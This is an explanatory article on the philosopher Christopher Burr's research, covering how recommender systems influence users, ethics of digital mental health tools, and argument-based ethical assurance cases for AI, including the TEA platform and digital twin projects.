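# Christopher Burr on argument-based assurance for trustworthy and ethical AI

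## Burr's career and his early work on persuasion, well-being and mental health

Christopher Burr is a philosopher of cognitive science and artificial intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI. He holds that people who make an ethical claim about a system, such as that it is fair, should defend it the way safety engineers defend a claim that an aircraft is safe. Engineers use an assurance case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system has a stated property in a stated context. Argument-based assurance is the practice of building such cases to give other people warranted confidence in a claim. Burr and his colleague David Leslie extended the practice from safety to goals such as fairness and explainability, and the extended method now has its own open-source software platform. Burr's earlier publications are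 mostly about how people make decisions and how software influences them.

Burr took his doctorate in philosophy at the University of Bristol in 2017, with a thesis called *Embodied Decisions and the Predictive Brain*. According to the abstracts on PhilPeople, an online index of philosophers' work, he challenged the traditional view that an agent decides in stages, by gathering perceptual evidence, deliberating over the options and then committing to one. He drew on research that treats choosing as closely linked to perceiving and acting, and connected it with predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by predicting its sensory input and reducing the errors in its predictions. He then moved to Bristol's computer science department to study the ethical and epistemological effects of big data and AI. His Oxford Internet Institute staff profile, *Dr Christopher Burr*, lists him as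 a postdoctoral researcher there from October 2018 to January 2020 and a research associate from March 2020 to March 2021. He went on to the Turing, where he was Senior Researcher in Trustworthy Systems in May 2026, according to Digital Catapult's *UK Digital Twin Centre convenes leading universities to accelerate digital twin innovation* (2026).

### How software agents steer their users

The most formal of Burr's early papers, *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018), dates from his Bristol years. It models what happens when a program's reward depends on a person's behaviour. The paper defines an "intelligent software agent" as a program that has a model of its environment, acts on that model to reach its goals, and updates the model from the results. In the cases it discusses, the environment includes a person.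 For example, a recommender system picks a few videos from a huge catalogue, and the user clicks on one or leaves. The system receives the click as a reward and uses it to decide what to show next time.

The authors describe both parties with the standard formula of decision theory. An agent in state s assigns each available action a an expected utility:

EU(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) × U(a, s′)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes s′. P is the probability of each outcome given the action and represents the agent's beliefs. U is the value of the outcome to the agent and represents its goals. The agent picks the action with the highest total. For a recommender system, the outcomes that matter are things the user might do, so it favours actions that make a click more likely. Whether the user also benefits depends on how closely the user's utility function matches the system's. Instead of computing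 the whole sum, both the system and the user rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that work well in familiar settings. Human heuristics are regular enough for software to exploit.

Burr and colleagues classify influence by which part of this formula it affects. Coercion restricts the user's possible actions. Their mild example is a site that makes visitors watch a promotional video before they can get the information they want. Deception, such as clickbait, distorts the user's estimate of what an option is worth, so the user chooses rationally but on false premises. They call all other influence persuasion and divide it into trading and nudging. A system trades when it uses information about the user's goals to offer something that benefits both sides, like a news site that gets clicks by showing articles the reader values. It nudges when it uses the user's biases to influence a choice without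 changing the payoffs, through the order of the options, a default setting, an emotional association or a hint about what other people chose. Nudges can benefit the user, like a well-timed reminder from a fitness tracker, or steer the user towards an item that mainly benefits the system.

Coercion is the most disputable of these categories. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* (2021) defines it more narrowly, as removing meaningful options or making offers that a person cannot refuse. Under that definition, most recommender systems do not coerce anyone, and the unskippable video would probably not qualify either, since the viewer can usually close the page. Burr and colleagues acknowledge that some cases are hard to classify, and cite a German antitrust case about whether Facebook used its popularity to force users into accepting its terms on personal data. The narrower definition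 seems closer to ordinary usage, but little of the rest of the 2018 argument depends on the word.

Designers of recommender systems commonly use the click-through rate, the proportion of recommendations that users click on, as a stand-in for relevance, but a high rate doesn't always mean that the recommendations are relevant. Burr and colleagues cite data from Time Well Spent and Moment.io in which people used Facebook for an average of 59 minutes a day and 64% of users regretted their use of it. They also cite a 2012 experiment, on which Cristianini worked, that modelled which headlines drew the most clicks at several news outlets. When the experimenters applied the model of the BBC's audience to 33 outlets, it ranked the Daily Mirror, the Daily Mail and the Sun above the BBC. Burr and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that such systems learn what people find hard to resist,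 which may differ from what they want.

This bears on the value alignment problem, which is how to get an autonomous system to pursue goals that match human values. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his collaborators had proposed making a machine uncertain about the reward function it has inferred, so that it acts cautiously in unfamiliar settings. Burr and colleagues thought the idea worth exploring but doubted that it would be enough. People decide partly by fast habit and partly by slow deliberation, and a record of clicks does not show which produced a particular choice. A cautious machine would still have to select which of the two to serve. Caution would also not resolve conflicts between users' interests, as when a ride-sharing driver wants a high fare and the passenger wants a low one.

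The paper is more tentative about long-term effects. A reader who clicks on a partisan article might be shown more like it, shift their views a little, and then click on something more extreme. Similar loops might turn a rewarding app into a compulsion. The research reviewed in the paper only partly supports this account. A team working with Facebook found that the site's algorithm slightly reduced users' exposure to opposing views, and that the make-up of users' own networks limited it more. Another group found that political polarisation in the United States had grown most among the people least likely to use the internet. Burr and his colleagues judged the evidence on behavioural addiction insufficient to settle the matter. They suggest building in negative feedback, by occasionally showing opposing views or limiting consumption, but give several reasons to hesitate. This may be paternalistic,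 and some minority groups value online spaces where they are free from criticism. Corrections sometimes entrench the belief they target, though researchers dispute how often. Companies that depend on engagement would also lose money.

A system that steers people also has to observe them, and *Can Machines Read our Minds?* (Burr and Cristianini, 2019) examines this half of the feedback loop. Burr and Cristianini present the paper as building on the 2018 framework. They reviewed 26 studies covering 17 kinds of psychological construct, including emotions, intelligence, personality and depression. In most of the studies, researchers collect test scores or diagnoses from a group of people, along with samples of their behaviour, and train an algorithm to predict the scores or diagnoses from the behaviour. They can then apply the algorithm to someone who never took the test. The best-known example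 is MyPersonality, a Facebook application from the University of Cambridge. Its researchers used the "likes" of 58,466 users to predict scores for openness to experience with a correlation of 0.43, and scores on a short intelligence test with a correlation of 0.39.

Burr and Cristianini answer yes to their title question for a variety of constructs, meaning that machines can infer probabilistic information about them. This is a fairly weak yes, because a correlation of 0.43 leaves about four-fifths of the variation in scores unexplained. Some results also generalised poorly. One neural network recognised emotions in faces with almost 96% accuracy on a single collection of photographs, but only about 65% across collections. Their review was not systematic, and they say that many of the reported accuracies were too low for practical use.

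The techniques can do harm even when their accuracy for individuals is low, because a small advantage adds up over a large population. The 2018 paper had already cited experiments on 3.5 million people in which advertisements matched to personality drew up to 40% more clicks, and up to 50% more purchases, than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. Burr and Cristianini distinguish four things an organisation might do with inferred traits: diagnose a condition, predict behaviour, persuade, or (more speculatively) control a mental state directly. They argue that the ethics of consent varies with the use. Someone who does not mind advertisements being chosen using an inferred trait may object strongly to software that tries to alter their mood. They also think that accepting a privacy policy is not adequate consent, since users often cannot know what a device collects. They cite a test in which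 an idle Android phone sent about 900 data samples to Google's servers in 24 hours.

### Digital well-being and mental health technology

At Oxford, Burr joined a project on the ethics of digital well-being with the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo. *The Ethics of Digital Well-Being* (Burr, Taddeo and Floridi, 2020) uses the term "digital well-being" for the effect of digital technologies on what makes a life good for the person living it. The paper reviews the literature on healthcare, education and employment, governance and social development, and media and entertainment. Three themes recur across these areas: positive computing (designing technology to support well-being), personalised interaction between people and computers, and autonomy.

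Much of their discussion of healthcare concerns what they call a transfer of care. Companies sell monitoring devices and health apps as a source of independence, but these products can move work and responsibility from professionals to patients and their families. Someone who gets a worrying result from a doctor also gets help understanding it, but most of the British online genetic testing services in one study that Burr and colleagues cite offered no such help. They also identify a gap in the research on software that detects stress in students and employees, whose developers seldom ask whether constant measurement might make people feel worse. In September 2026, Montag and Elhai (2026) still described "digital well-being" as a blurry concept and called for a consensus on it in *The jingle jangle fallacy in digital well-being research is hindering scientific progress*.

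The work on mental health is more concrete. Burr, Morley and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Psychiatry*, examined AI that assesses, diagnoses or treats mental health problems, especially its spread beyond the clinic into education, employment, financial services, social media and the market for well-being apps. Inside a healthcare system, professional duties and regulation govern what happens after a diagnosis. An employer or a bank that infers depression from someone's data has no comparable framework. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority had encouraged firms to spot danger signals and act before customers got into difficulty, which raises the question of whether a bank that spots such signals has an obligation to a customer who has not asked for help and may not know that they are unwell. Facebook ran a tool that flagged users at risk of suicide. Its reviewers could then send the user information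 or contact emergency services, but it was unclear how often they did either. Burr and colleagues say the most notable question their analysis leaves open is when an organisation has a right or a duty to intervene.

They are firmer about commercial apps. In one evaluation they cite, 30% of the mental health apps claimed to improve symptoms or mood and 10% claimed they could detect or diagnose a condition, but only two apps gave any details of direct evidence for their claims. Regulation offered limited protection. An app that promises to treat a particular disease is likely to count as a medical device and attract scrutiny, while one that promises to "boost mood" may escape it.

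Burr and colleagues also worry about "epidemiological inflation", the possibility that tools for finding mental health problems help to make them more common. Without clear guidance on liability, developers will tend to prefer false alarms to missed cases, assuming that an unnecessary referral does less harm. Burr and colleagues point out that nobody can say whether this policy is justified without knowing how much anxiety the false alarms cause, and they concede that the evidence on inflation is thin. They recommend that governments fund the missing research and that policymakers write standards covering liability, and they suggest that app stores require developers to submit health apps to the relevant health authority before uploading them. Microsoft Research funded the work through a grant to Floridi.

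In a companion piece, *Empowerment or Engagement?*, Burr and Morley (2020) criticise the claim, often made in health policy documents, that such technology will "empower" patients. The claim assumes that better-informed people will look after themselves better, but Burr and Morley argue that many patients face earlier obstacles. A depressive episode can impair a person's ability to appreciate how information bears on their own decisions. People may also lack the resources, confidence or willingness to use a service at all, and these problems can make one another worse. For example, someone who loses income may give up a smartphone contract, become less inclined to seek help in other ways, and lose confidence in their ability to get better. Burr and Morley conclude that genuine empowerment depends on first removing such barriers.

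Technology can sometimes do that. Burr and Morley cite a study of whether virtual interviewers could make military personnel more willing to report symptoms of post-traumatic stress, by sparing them the stigma of telling a person. But they acknowledge that a fully informed patient may decide against treatment, perhaps because the condition is part of how they understand themselves, and that respect for autonomy covers that decision too. Low uptake of an app is therefore ambiguous evidence. They also found a gap in the standards that England's National Health Service used to evaluate digital products. These required stronger evidence for riskier tools, but they were not designed for AI that keeps adapting and were less relevant to apps that people download for themselves.

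### Assurance cases and the digital mental healthcare project

Assurance cases grew out of safety cases, the documents in which the operator of a hazardous installation argues that it is acceptably safe. Lord Cullen's public inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people, was a landmark in Britain. In 1990, Cullen recommended that offshore operators submit a safety case to the regulator. Under a purely prescriptive regime, a company can meet its obligations by following a list of rules, whereas a safety case requires it to state what it is claiming about its own installation and explain why the evidence supports the claim. The same form of argument works for other properties, such as security or reliability, and "assurance case" is the general name. The Alan Turing Institute's *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies*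 records that engineers had used the method mainly in safety-critical fields such as aviation, and largely for goals of technical and physical safety.

Burr applied argument-based assurance to mental health technology in a project called "Trustworthy Assurance of Digital Mental Healthcare". He writes on his website's *Additional Resources* page that he was its principal investigator until July 2022, with funding from UK Research and Innovation, the national funding body, and support from the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub. The project aimed to develop a method for assuring ethical claims about data-driven technologies in mental healthcare, from their design through to their use. These technologies range from well-being apps and virtual reality to software that supports clinicians' decisions and headbands that record the brain's electrical activity. Burr and Powell set out the results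 in a 2022 policy report.

The team held a series of events with stakeholders in 2022 and worked with them on two argument patterns, reusable templates that developers can use to start building a case. The fairness pattern covers bias mitigation, non-discrimination, non-exclusion and equitable impact. Besides showing that an algorithm makes equally few errors for different groups of patients, a developer following it would have to address who is unable to use the product, and who benefits and who is harmed once it is in use. The explainability pattern covers transparency and accountability, but also informed and autonomous decision-making by the people affected, responsible governance of the project, and sustainable impact. A technique that shows which inputs drove a prediction would therefore be one piece of evidence among several.

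The Alan Turing Institute says it started from safety engineering because the method already had standards, norms and established good practice, and the team could add ethical goals to it. The Institute expects a written case to bring together scattered evidence, including model cards (short documents describing a model's performance and intended uses), and to make tacit assumptions explicit. It also expects the case to give patients and other affected people something definite to contest, because it sets out the developer's grounds for claiming, say, that a classifier does not discriminate.

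These benefits are plausible, but the Institute's evidence for them is limited. Its case study was written by the people who developed the method. It includes no finished assurance case for a working product and no comparison with teams that used a different form of assessment. It also doesn't identify the stakeholders who helped to write the patterns, which matters especially here because a patient, a clinician and an app developer could easily disagree about what an equitable impact is. The Institute acknowledges that an assurance case needs deliberation and expertise from across a project team, which can take a lot of time, and that large or scattered teams may find this a barrier.

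## How an ethical assurance case is built

Burr and David Leslie published their method in *Ethical assurance* (2022), an article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, after releasing it as a preprint in October 2021. They apply the assurance case to normative claims about a system, which involve value judgements, such as the claim that a tool treats patients fairly. They want others to be able to review the argument. They say the safety engineers' method needs extending because a power station, for example, can run safely and reliably while polluting its surroundings. They concede that an engineer could count pollution as a safety problem, but think that in practice safety tends to be understood in terms of technical and legal standards.

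### The project lifecycle

An ethical assurance case covers the whole project, including decisions made before a model is trained. Burr and Leslie divide a project into design, development and deployment. During design, a team plans the project, formulates the problem, and obtains and explores data. During development, it prepares the data, then selects, trains, tests and reports on a model. During deployment, it builds the model into a working system, trains the system's users, monitors the system, and eventually updates or withdraws it. They draw these stages as a spiral, because the end of one system often starts the planning of another. Teams also go back a step when they find a problem.

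Ethical choices come up throughout a project. For example, a team that wants to identify children "at risk" has to pick something measurable to predict, such as whether a child goes into care within six months of a visit from child protective services. Someone has to decide whether this is a reasonable stand-in for being at risk, because later accuracy tests only measure how well the model predicts the stand-in. During development, leaving out data on deprivation can make a diagnostic model less fair. After release, a model's performance may decline as the population changes, so Burr and Leslie want teams to decide during planning what level of decline should trigger action.

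At each stage the team goes through a cycle of reflection, action and justification. It reflects on its ethical goals and the properties the project or system would need to meet them, acts to bring those properties about, and then compiles evidence of what it did. Burr, Arana and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare*, trace this cycle to 2019 guidance on AI ethics for the British public sector.

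Burr and Leslie illustrate the cycle with the goal of sustainability, which for them includes continuing attention to the harm a system might do to people. A team assesses the likely impacts during planning, and the assessment becomes evidence that the team has met the goal for the design phase. This inference seems too quick, because the assessment most directly supports the claim that the team carried one out. It might have found serious problems, or the team might have ignored it.

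### Building a case for a hospital triage tool

The article's main example is an imaginary hospital tool that sorts incoming patients. A machine-learning model takes a patient's symptoms and physiological measurements (X) and estimates the risk that the patient's condition will deteriorate (Y). The tool then advises the clinician. The model learns from labelled examples, each pairing a set of measurements x with a known value of y, to find the best rule for predicting y from x.

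The team first worries that the tool could distribute health outcomes unfairly, through how it classifies patients and how it influences the clinician's diagnosis and choice of treatment. It also recognises that patients should take part in decisions about their care, which they can't do properly if nobody can explain the tool's output. In the preprint the team works this out itself, while in the journal version it learns this partly from patients and other stakeholders. Fairness and explainability could have separate assurance cases or share one. Burr and Leslie treat explainability as part of the case for fairness, mainly to keep the example simple.

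The goal claim, at the top of the case, should be specific. "This decision support tool is fair" is too vague because it doesn't specify which notion of fairness the team means. A better first attempt is "The use of the decision support tool helps advance health equity". The final version is that the tool can help to advance health equity when healthcare professionals use it in a formal healthcare setting. This claim identifies a system, a context and a value, and the team attaches a fuller description of each, including the type of algorithm and a definition of health equity. The context can change what the value requires. For example, a team would specify explainability very differently for mental health patients who lack the capacity to make their own decisions than for consenting adults with cancer.

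The final version is more specific about the setting, but it is weaker in one respect, because "helps" has become "can help". A tool that improved equity in a single hospital would arguably satisfy that wording. The claim also lacks a comparison, such as triage by nurses without the tool. Its meaning depends heavily on the attached definition of health equity. Burr, Arana and colleagues start from the World Health Organization's account, under which groups should not differ in health in ways that are unfair, avoidable and remediable. A team that adopted this account would still have to decide which differences are unfair.

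The team next makes property claims about what it did or what the system is like. One risk in the triage project is diagnostic access bias. Some people have less access to health services, so their illnesses may be missing from the data or recorded inaccurately. The team asks clinical experts and social care workers who know the site to examine the dataset. It then claims that independent experts assessed the data and that the team minimised the effect of bias before developing the model. Burr and Leslie say that this claim may be necessary but can't establish the goal alone. The case also needs claims about the system itself, for instance that clinicians can investigate and challenge an assessment they think is wrong.

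The claim about the experts contains two claims that need different evidence. Minutes of a meeting could show that the experts examined the data, but showing that little bias remained would take further evidence, such as a comparison between the dataset and the local population.

Burr and Leslie separate a piece of evidence, such as a test report, from the evidential claim, a statement of what the evidence shows. One document, such as an equality impact assessment, can support several property claims. They also allow claims without documents when the claim is obvious or the reader already trusts the team. An external auditor is likely to want more documents than a colleague.

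The last element is the warrant, the reason the evidence supports the claim. Burr and Leslie take the idea from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin and give the example of a knock at the door, which makes it very likely that your friend has arrived only if you were expecting them at that time. In the triage project, the team adjusts the model's output after training so that it no longer correlates with a protected attribute, such as ethnicity. Test results can show that the adjustment worked, but not that it was the right one to make.

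Suppose that 20 in every 100 patients from group A will deteriorate, and 10 in every 100 from group B. A perfect tool would flag exactly those patients, so its flags would correlate with group membership. To remove the correlation, the team would have to flag the same share of each group. If that share were 15 in every 100, the tool would miss at least five patients who needed help in every 100 from group A, and raise at least five false alarms in every 100 from group B.

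The equal shares in this example satisfy a condition called statistical parity. Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024), in *Fair by design*, set it beside another condition, predictive equality, which requires equal false-positive rates:

Statistical parity: P(flag | A) = P(flag | B)

Predictive equality: P(flag | A, no deterioration) = P(flag | B, no deterioration)

The perfect tool fails the parity condition but meets the other condition, because it raises no false alarms in either group. Parity might still be defensible if, for example, the recorded difference between the groups came from biased diagnosis, but the team would have to argue for that.

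Burr and Leslie's warrant is that the constraint is legitimate because a representative group of stakeholders and experts deliberated and chose it as the most appropriate way to put the project's notion of fairness into practice. This describes who made the choice and how, but gives no clinical reason for it. A representative group could choose badly, especially if nobody had shown it a calculation like the one above. The warrant would be stronger if it included the group's reasons.

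Burr and Leslie acknowledge that teams may only be able to write out the full argument after they have the claims and evidence, which creates a risk of rationalising after the fact. They think writing it out is still useful because it can reveal that a link in the argument rests on a faulty assumption and that the team has more work to do.

### Judging the evidence

Burr and Leslie borrow three tests from the law to decide what should count as evidence. Evidence is relevant if it bears on the truth of the claim, and material if it could affect the outcome. If both sides accept that someone broke a contract, further proof of the breach is relevant in the ordinary sense but not material. Evidence is admissible if no rule excludes it for other reasons, such as the rule against hearsay.

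Relevance and materiality transfer fairly easily to the triage tool. Error rates for each ethnic group are relevant to its fairness, while proof that the hospital bought the tool is immaterial if nobody disputes the purchase. Admissibility is harder to transfer because a court has settled rules and a judge to apply them, and ethical assurance so far has neither. Burr and Leslie say they can't offer a general answer about which particular items of evidence to accept.

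They also ask reviewers to judge a case at three levels:

- how much an item of evidence contributes to a particular property claim
- whether the evidence for that claim, taken together, is sufficient
- whether the whole case is sufficient to establish the goal claim

Evidence can be strong at the lower levels while the case as a whole fails. Burr, Arana and colleagues describe an imaginary diagnostic tool whose developers take its 98% accuracy as evidence that it is safe to deploy. In their illustration, the tool is right about all 98 patients in one group and wrong about both patients in another. The accuracy figure is good evidence of average performance, but it is weak evidence that the tool is safe for everyone, and it hides a serious fairness problem.

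For Burr and Leslie, whether something counts as evidence also depends on whether the recipient thinks it supports a reasonable inference. This fits their view of a case as part of a conversation, but it means that an undemanding recipient lowers the standard. They try to limit this problem by asking that the goal claim rest on a value that all the parties can accept, such as human dignity.

### From principles to a particular case

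People who agree on a value may still disagree about what it requires. Burr and Leslie therefore treat ethical principles as starting points for deliberation, an idea they take mainly from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's work on biomedical ethics. A principle gives a *pro tanto* reason, which counts in favour of an action but can be outweighed by stronger reasons. Principles also need to be specified for each project. Respect for autonomy would mean different things for a chatbot that teaches children and one that helps assess people with mental health disorders. A clinician may sometimes have to restrict a severely ill patient's freedom, but can still respect the patient's autonomy in how they provide care.

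Burr and Leslie compare this process to John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. The result is justified for now but defeasible, since new objections or evidence can overturn it. They therefore call an assurance case a living document. The team starts with an outline, fills it in as the design develops, and revises it once the system is in use.

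A team could specify "fairness" as whatever its system already does. To guard against this, Burr and Leslie require the deliberation to be inclusive and to follow a fair and rational procedure. The result therefore depends a good deal on who takes part, which the method doesn't settle in advance.

Later work gives teams a standard set of principles to start from, under the acronym SAFE-D. Burr, Arana and colleagues list them as:

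- **S**ustainability
- **A**ccountability
- **F**airness
- **E**xplainability
- **D**ata stewardship

Each principle has core attributes, which are narrower properties that a team can use to organise the claims beneath the principle's goal. This scheme treats safety as a core attribute of sustainability, but other publications from the group make it a separate principle and use the acronym SSAFE-D.

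The principles overlap in practice. In the workshops for Burr's mental health project, participants sometimes discussed transparency as a way to hold organisations to account, and sometimes as something users need to give informed consent. According to the Alan Turing Institute's online edition of *Trustworthy Assurance of Digital Mental Healthcare* (Burr and Powell, 2022), these concerns could fall under more than one SAFE-D principle. The team framed its second argument pattern around explainability partly to cover as many of these concerns as possible.

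### A simpler notation

Patients and other non-specialists need to be able to read the case to take part in the deliberation. Safety engineers often use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s for drawing such cases as diagrams. Its main elements are goals, strategies, solutions (the evidence), contexts, assumptions and justifications, connected by different kinds of arrow. Burr and Leslie keep the tree shape, with the goal at the top and support running upwards from the evidence, but they deliberately chose a simpler, less expressive notation to make it accessible. They left open whether a later version would use GSN or conform to an existing technical standard.

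Simplifying an assurance case can weaken it if the parts removed are those that people most often leave unstated. In 2021, Burr and Leslie called the warrant, which connects evidence to a claim, absolutely crucial. Three years later, Kaas and colleagues described an assurance case as having three basic elements, namely a top-level claim, intermediate claims and evidence. They ask a team to document the connection between evidence and claim when a reader would need specialist knowledge to see it. This makes the diagram tidier, but the choice of a fairness constraint can look obvious to a reader who doesn't know the alternatives. The triage example suggests that a written warrant is most useful in such cases.

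### Argument patterns and the diabetes tool

Burr and Leslie caution that argument patterns, the templates for building a case, don't transfer well between fields. A pattern for the security of financial software would look very different from one for the safety of medical devices.

Burr and Leslie argue that ethical patterns will have more legitimacy if they come from real cases than if someone prescribes them from above. If several teams built cases about protecting human dignity in automated criminal justice decisions, and their arguments converged on the same structure, later teams would have a good reason to start with it. The approach is sensible, but convergence could also mean that the teams copied one another or shared a blind spot. A mistaken idea of dignity could also go unnoticed for much longer than a bad safety argument, which an accident may eventually expose. Burr and Leslie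 also suggest developing patterns through deliberation with stakeholders, which is closer to what the mental health project did.

*Fair by design* offers a "fairness considerations map", which is looser than a pattern. It lists fairness claims for a team to consider at each stage of the lifecycle. Kaas and colleagues describe the map as a proof of concept that doesn't cover everything. They apply it to a tool that predicts whether patients with Type 2 diabetes are at high risk of developing hypertension, for instance within the next six months. The developers started with a Bradford primary care dataset of more than a million patients, which included 476,000 records of people with Type 2 diabetes.

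Kaas and colleagues' top-level claim is that the tool is fair, which is close to the wording that Burr and Leslie had rejected as too vague. They use lower-level claims to make it precise. The claim below it might be that the tool does not discriminate against patients, and the claim below that might be that it does not discriminate against marginalised groups of patients. This can work, provided somebody checks whether the lower-level claims are together enough to establish fairness.

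The map is most useful where it draws attention to choices that developers often make by habit, including choices in this project:

| Stage | What the developers did | What a fairness case would have to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | Selected 42,000 records and filled gaps with averages from other patients | Why this way of handling missing data is adequate for every group |
| Choosing the models | Combined four types that are common in diabetes research | Why these models suit the purpose, beyond their popularity |
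| Testing | Used accuracy and Cohen's kappa, the default measures in their software | Why these measures are enough to assess the tool |

Filling gaps with averages could harm groups with less complete records, because their members would appear more typical in the data than they are. The test measures, accuracy and Cohen's kappa, might not reveal this because they describe the whole set of patients, as the 98% figure did. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, and kappa adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. Kaas and colleagues say that popular models and default measures are not inherently unfair, but that their use needs justifying. They don't report error rates for separate groups of patients or present a finished assurance case, so the example shows which questions a team should ask but doesn't establish that this tool is fair.

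The map also extends fairness to clinicians. If a hospital provides poor training, clinicians have to teach themselves to use the tool. If nobody has defined their role, they may take the blame for disagreeing with a correct prediction or following a bad one. If the hospital also expects them to monitor the tool, Kaas and colleagues say it has to explain why this is fair, perhaps because it pays them for the work or relieves them of other duties. Most statistical definitions of fairness concern only the people the model makes predictions about, so they leave out these burdens.

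Burr, Arana and colleagues use two case studies, the same diabetes tool and a heart-imaging platform called CemrgApp. They also add the "Unvirtuous Circle", a model of how inequity passes from the world into data, then into the design of a system, and then into the institutions that use it. For example, people who distrust clinics because of past discrimination may be missing from health records, and a system that learns from those records may serve them badly. The authors argue that a team can't verify fairness by looking only at technical development.

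Porter, Habli, McDermid and Kaas, researchers at York, took a more top-down route to argument patterns in *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems*, published online in 2023. Their pattern starts from justice, beneficence, non-maleficence and respect for human autonomy, with transparency in a supporting role, and combines them in one argument that using a system is ethically acceptable overall. A team can use such a pattern before anyone has built enough cases to generalise from, and is less likely to leave out an important principle just because earlier teams did. The disadvantage, from Burr and Leslie's point of view, is that the pattern hasn't yet been validated through use.

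The two approaches are closer in practice than this suggests. SAFE-D also gives teams a list of principles in advance, and Porter, Habli and Kaas all worked with Burr on *Fair by design* and the digital health report. The University of York describes joint research into whether GSN and the principles-based pattern could give Burr's method a more robust foundation.

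## The TEA platform and its use on digital twins

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute and the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy have turned the method into open-source software, the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) platform. Teams use its main part, a case builder, to draw assurance cases as diagrams in a web browser. The Alan Turing Institute's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* also describes a training curriculum and a community section where users can share cases and argument patterns.

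A user starts with a project, ideally early in its design, and builds the case step by step. Colleagues can comment on individual elements, for example to question a piece of evidence, and the user decides who may view or edit the case. According to the Alan Turing Institute and University of York's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, a team can use the result for its own quality checks or show it to an outside auditor. An organisation that wants to keep its arguments private can run its own copy of the software.

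### What goes into a case

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026), which Burr co-wrote, lists seven elements. The examples below apply them to the imaginary hospital triage tool.

| Element | Purpose | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal claim | Makes the main claim about the system | The tool can help to advance health equity |
| Context | Limits the claim to a system, its users and a setting | Clinicians use the tool in a hospital |
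| Strategy | Groups related claims without claiming anything itself | Argue separately about the data and the model |
| Property claim | Makes a narrower claim that supports the goal | Independent experts assessed the data |
| Evidence | Gives grounds for accepting a claim | Minutes of the experts' meeting |
| Assumption | Records what the argument takes for granted | Future patients will resemble past ones |
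| Justification | Records the team's reason for a choice | Why the team chose a particular fairness measure |

This list is closer to Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the platform's current focus, than the 2022 method was. Keane and colleagues explain that the software hides the detailed rules so users can build a valid case without learning them.

The list has no separate place for the evidential claim or the warrant that Burr and Leslie included. A team can put the same reasoning in an assumption or a justification, but neither is required. *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance* (Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple, 2025) leaves both out of its list of core components. A user could therefore follow current guidance and still omit the warrant.

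In September 2024 the platform had a waiting list for early testers, according to the Digital Twin Hub's *Navigating trust and ethics in the digital twin landscape*. The case builder is now available online, and the developers plan to add plugins in a later release. The Turing's page about the platform includes no figures on users or completed cases. The best evidence of how people use it comes from projects that Burr worked on, most of which involved digital twins.

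### The 2024 digital twins project

A digital twin is a virtual model of a physical system that receives data from the system and helps people make predictions or decisions about it. From March to September 2024, Burr led a project on how developers could show that their twins were trustworthy and ethical. It took its goals from the Gemini Principles, which the Centre for Digital Built Britain had published in December 2018 to guide the development of digital twins in the UK. There are nine principles in three groups:

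- purpose: public good, value creation and insight
- trust: security, openness and quality
- function: federation (connecting twins to one another), curation and evolution

The team surveyed people who build, study or govern digital twins. It tested the questions on four practitioners, then recruited respondents through newsletters and social media between 30 May and 31 July. The Alan Turing Institute's *Survey Methodology and Information* records 50 responses, 33 of them from the UK.

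Assurance of digital twins was mostly informal. In the Alan Turing Institute's *Analysis of Survey Results*, 68% of respondents carried it out in-house, usually without a specialist team, and only 6% used an outside provider. Respondents focused on technical and economic performance, paid less attention to safety and trustworthiness, and paid the least to ethical, legal and regulatory matters. Most (72%) said their organisation had no established definition or framework for a trustworthy and ethical digital twin.

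Most respondents rated every Gemini Principle as very or extremely relevant, but many found the principles only moderately valuable in practice. One wrote that "it is hard to objectively measure public good." The Institute replies, as Burr and Leslie might, that principles are only starting points for deliberation, but this doesn't give the respondent a way to measure public good. Federation received the most "extremely challenging" ratings. Just over half of respondents had considered sharing data or models to connect their twins with those of other organisations, and 67% of those who pursued this had difficulty establishing trust in the shared twin.

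Of 50 respondents, 24 (48%) thought a tool for argument-based assurance would increase trust in their digital twins, 38% were interested but wanted to know more, and 14% saw no value in it. This is encouraging for the platform, but the sample was small, and the respondents were volunteers who had not necessarily used such a tool. Other answers suggest that demand may be weaker. Most respondents were satisfied with how they communicated their assurance work, although 64% did so verbally in meetings and 42% had no structured way of doing it. Before adopting the platform, they most often wanted a demonstration that building an assurance case was worth the effort.

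The team also held workshops on health, infrastructure and the natural environment. *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Twins*, the project's December 2024 report by Burr, Anderson and colleagues, reports that priorities varied by field, with explainability prominent in healthcare, accuracy in environmental modelling and safety in infrastructure. The TEA Platform team drafted the health pattern for participants to revise. Its goal claim is that a twin's outputs are explainable to patients, and its context specifies that a trained professional gives the explanation in a clinical setting. A developer using the pattern would therefore need evidence about both the software and the conversation between clinician and patient.

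The Digital Twin Hub's *Trustworthy and ethical assurance of digital twins* lists the report's two case studies, from the British Antarctic Survey and a cardiac research programme called CVD-Net. The British Antarctic Survey is developing twins of polar environments and resources so that researchers can test "what if" questions faster than with traditional computer models. According to UKRI's *Networks of Cardiovascular Digital Twins (CVD-Net)*, CVD-Net is starting with pulmonary arterial hypertension, a life-threatening cardiovascular disease, and plans to build a basic twin and improve it over repeated cycles of testing. Doctors currently manage the disease using data from occasional clinic visits. In *Digital twins for cardiopulmonary medicine*, Niederer, Balmus, Burr and colleagues (2026) propose combining hospital and community data in a predictive model of each patient. Evidence for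 such a twin will be harder to collect in one respect, because nobody can observe how the same patient would have responded to a treatment they didn't receive.

### The airspace assurance case

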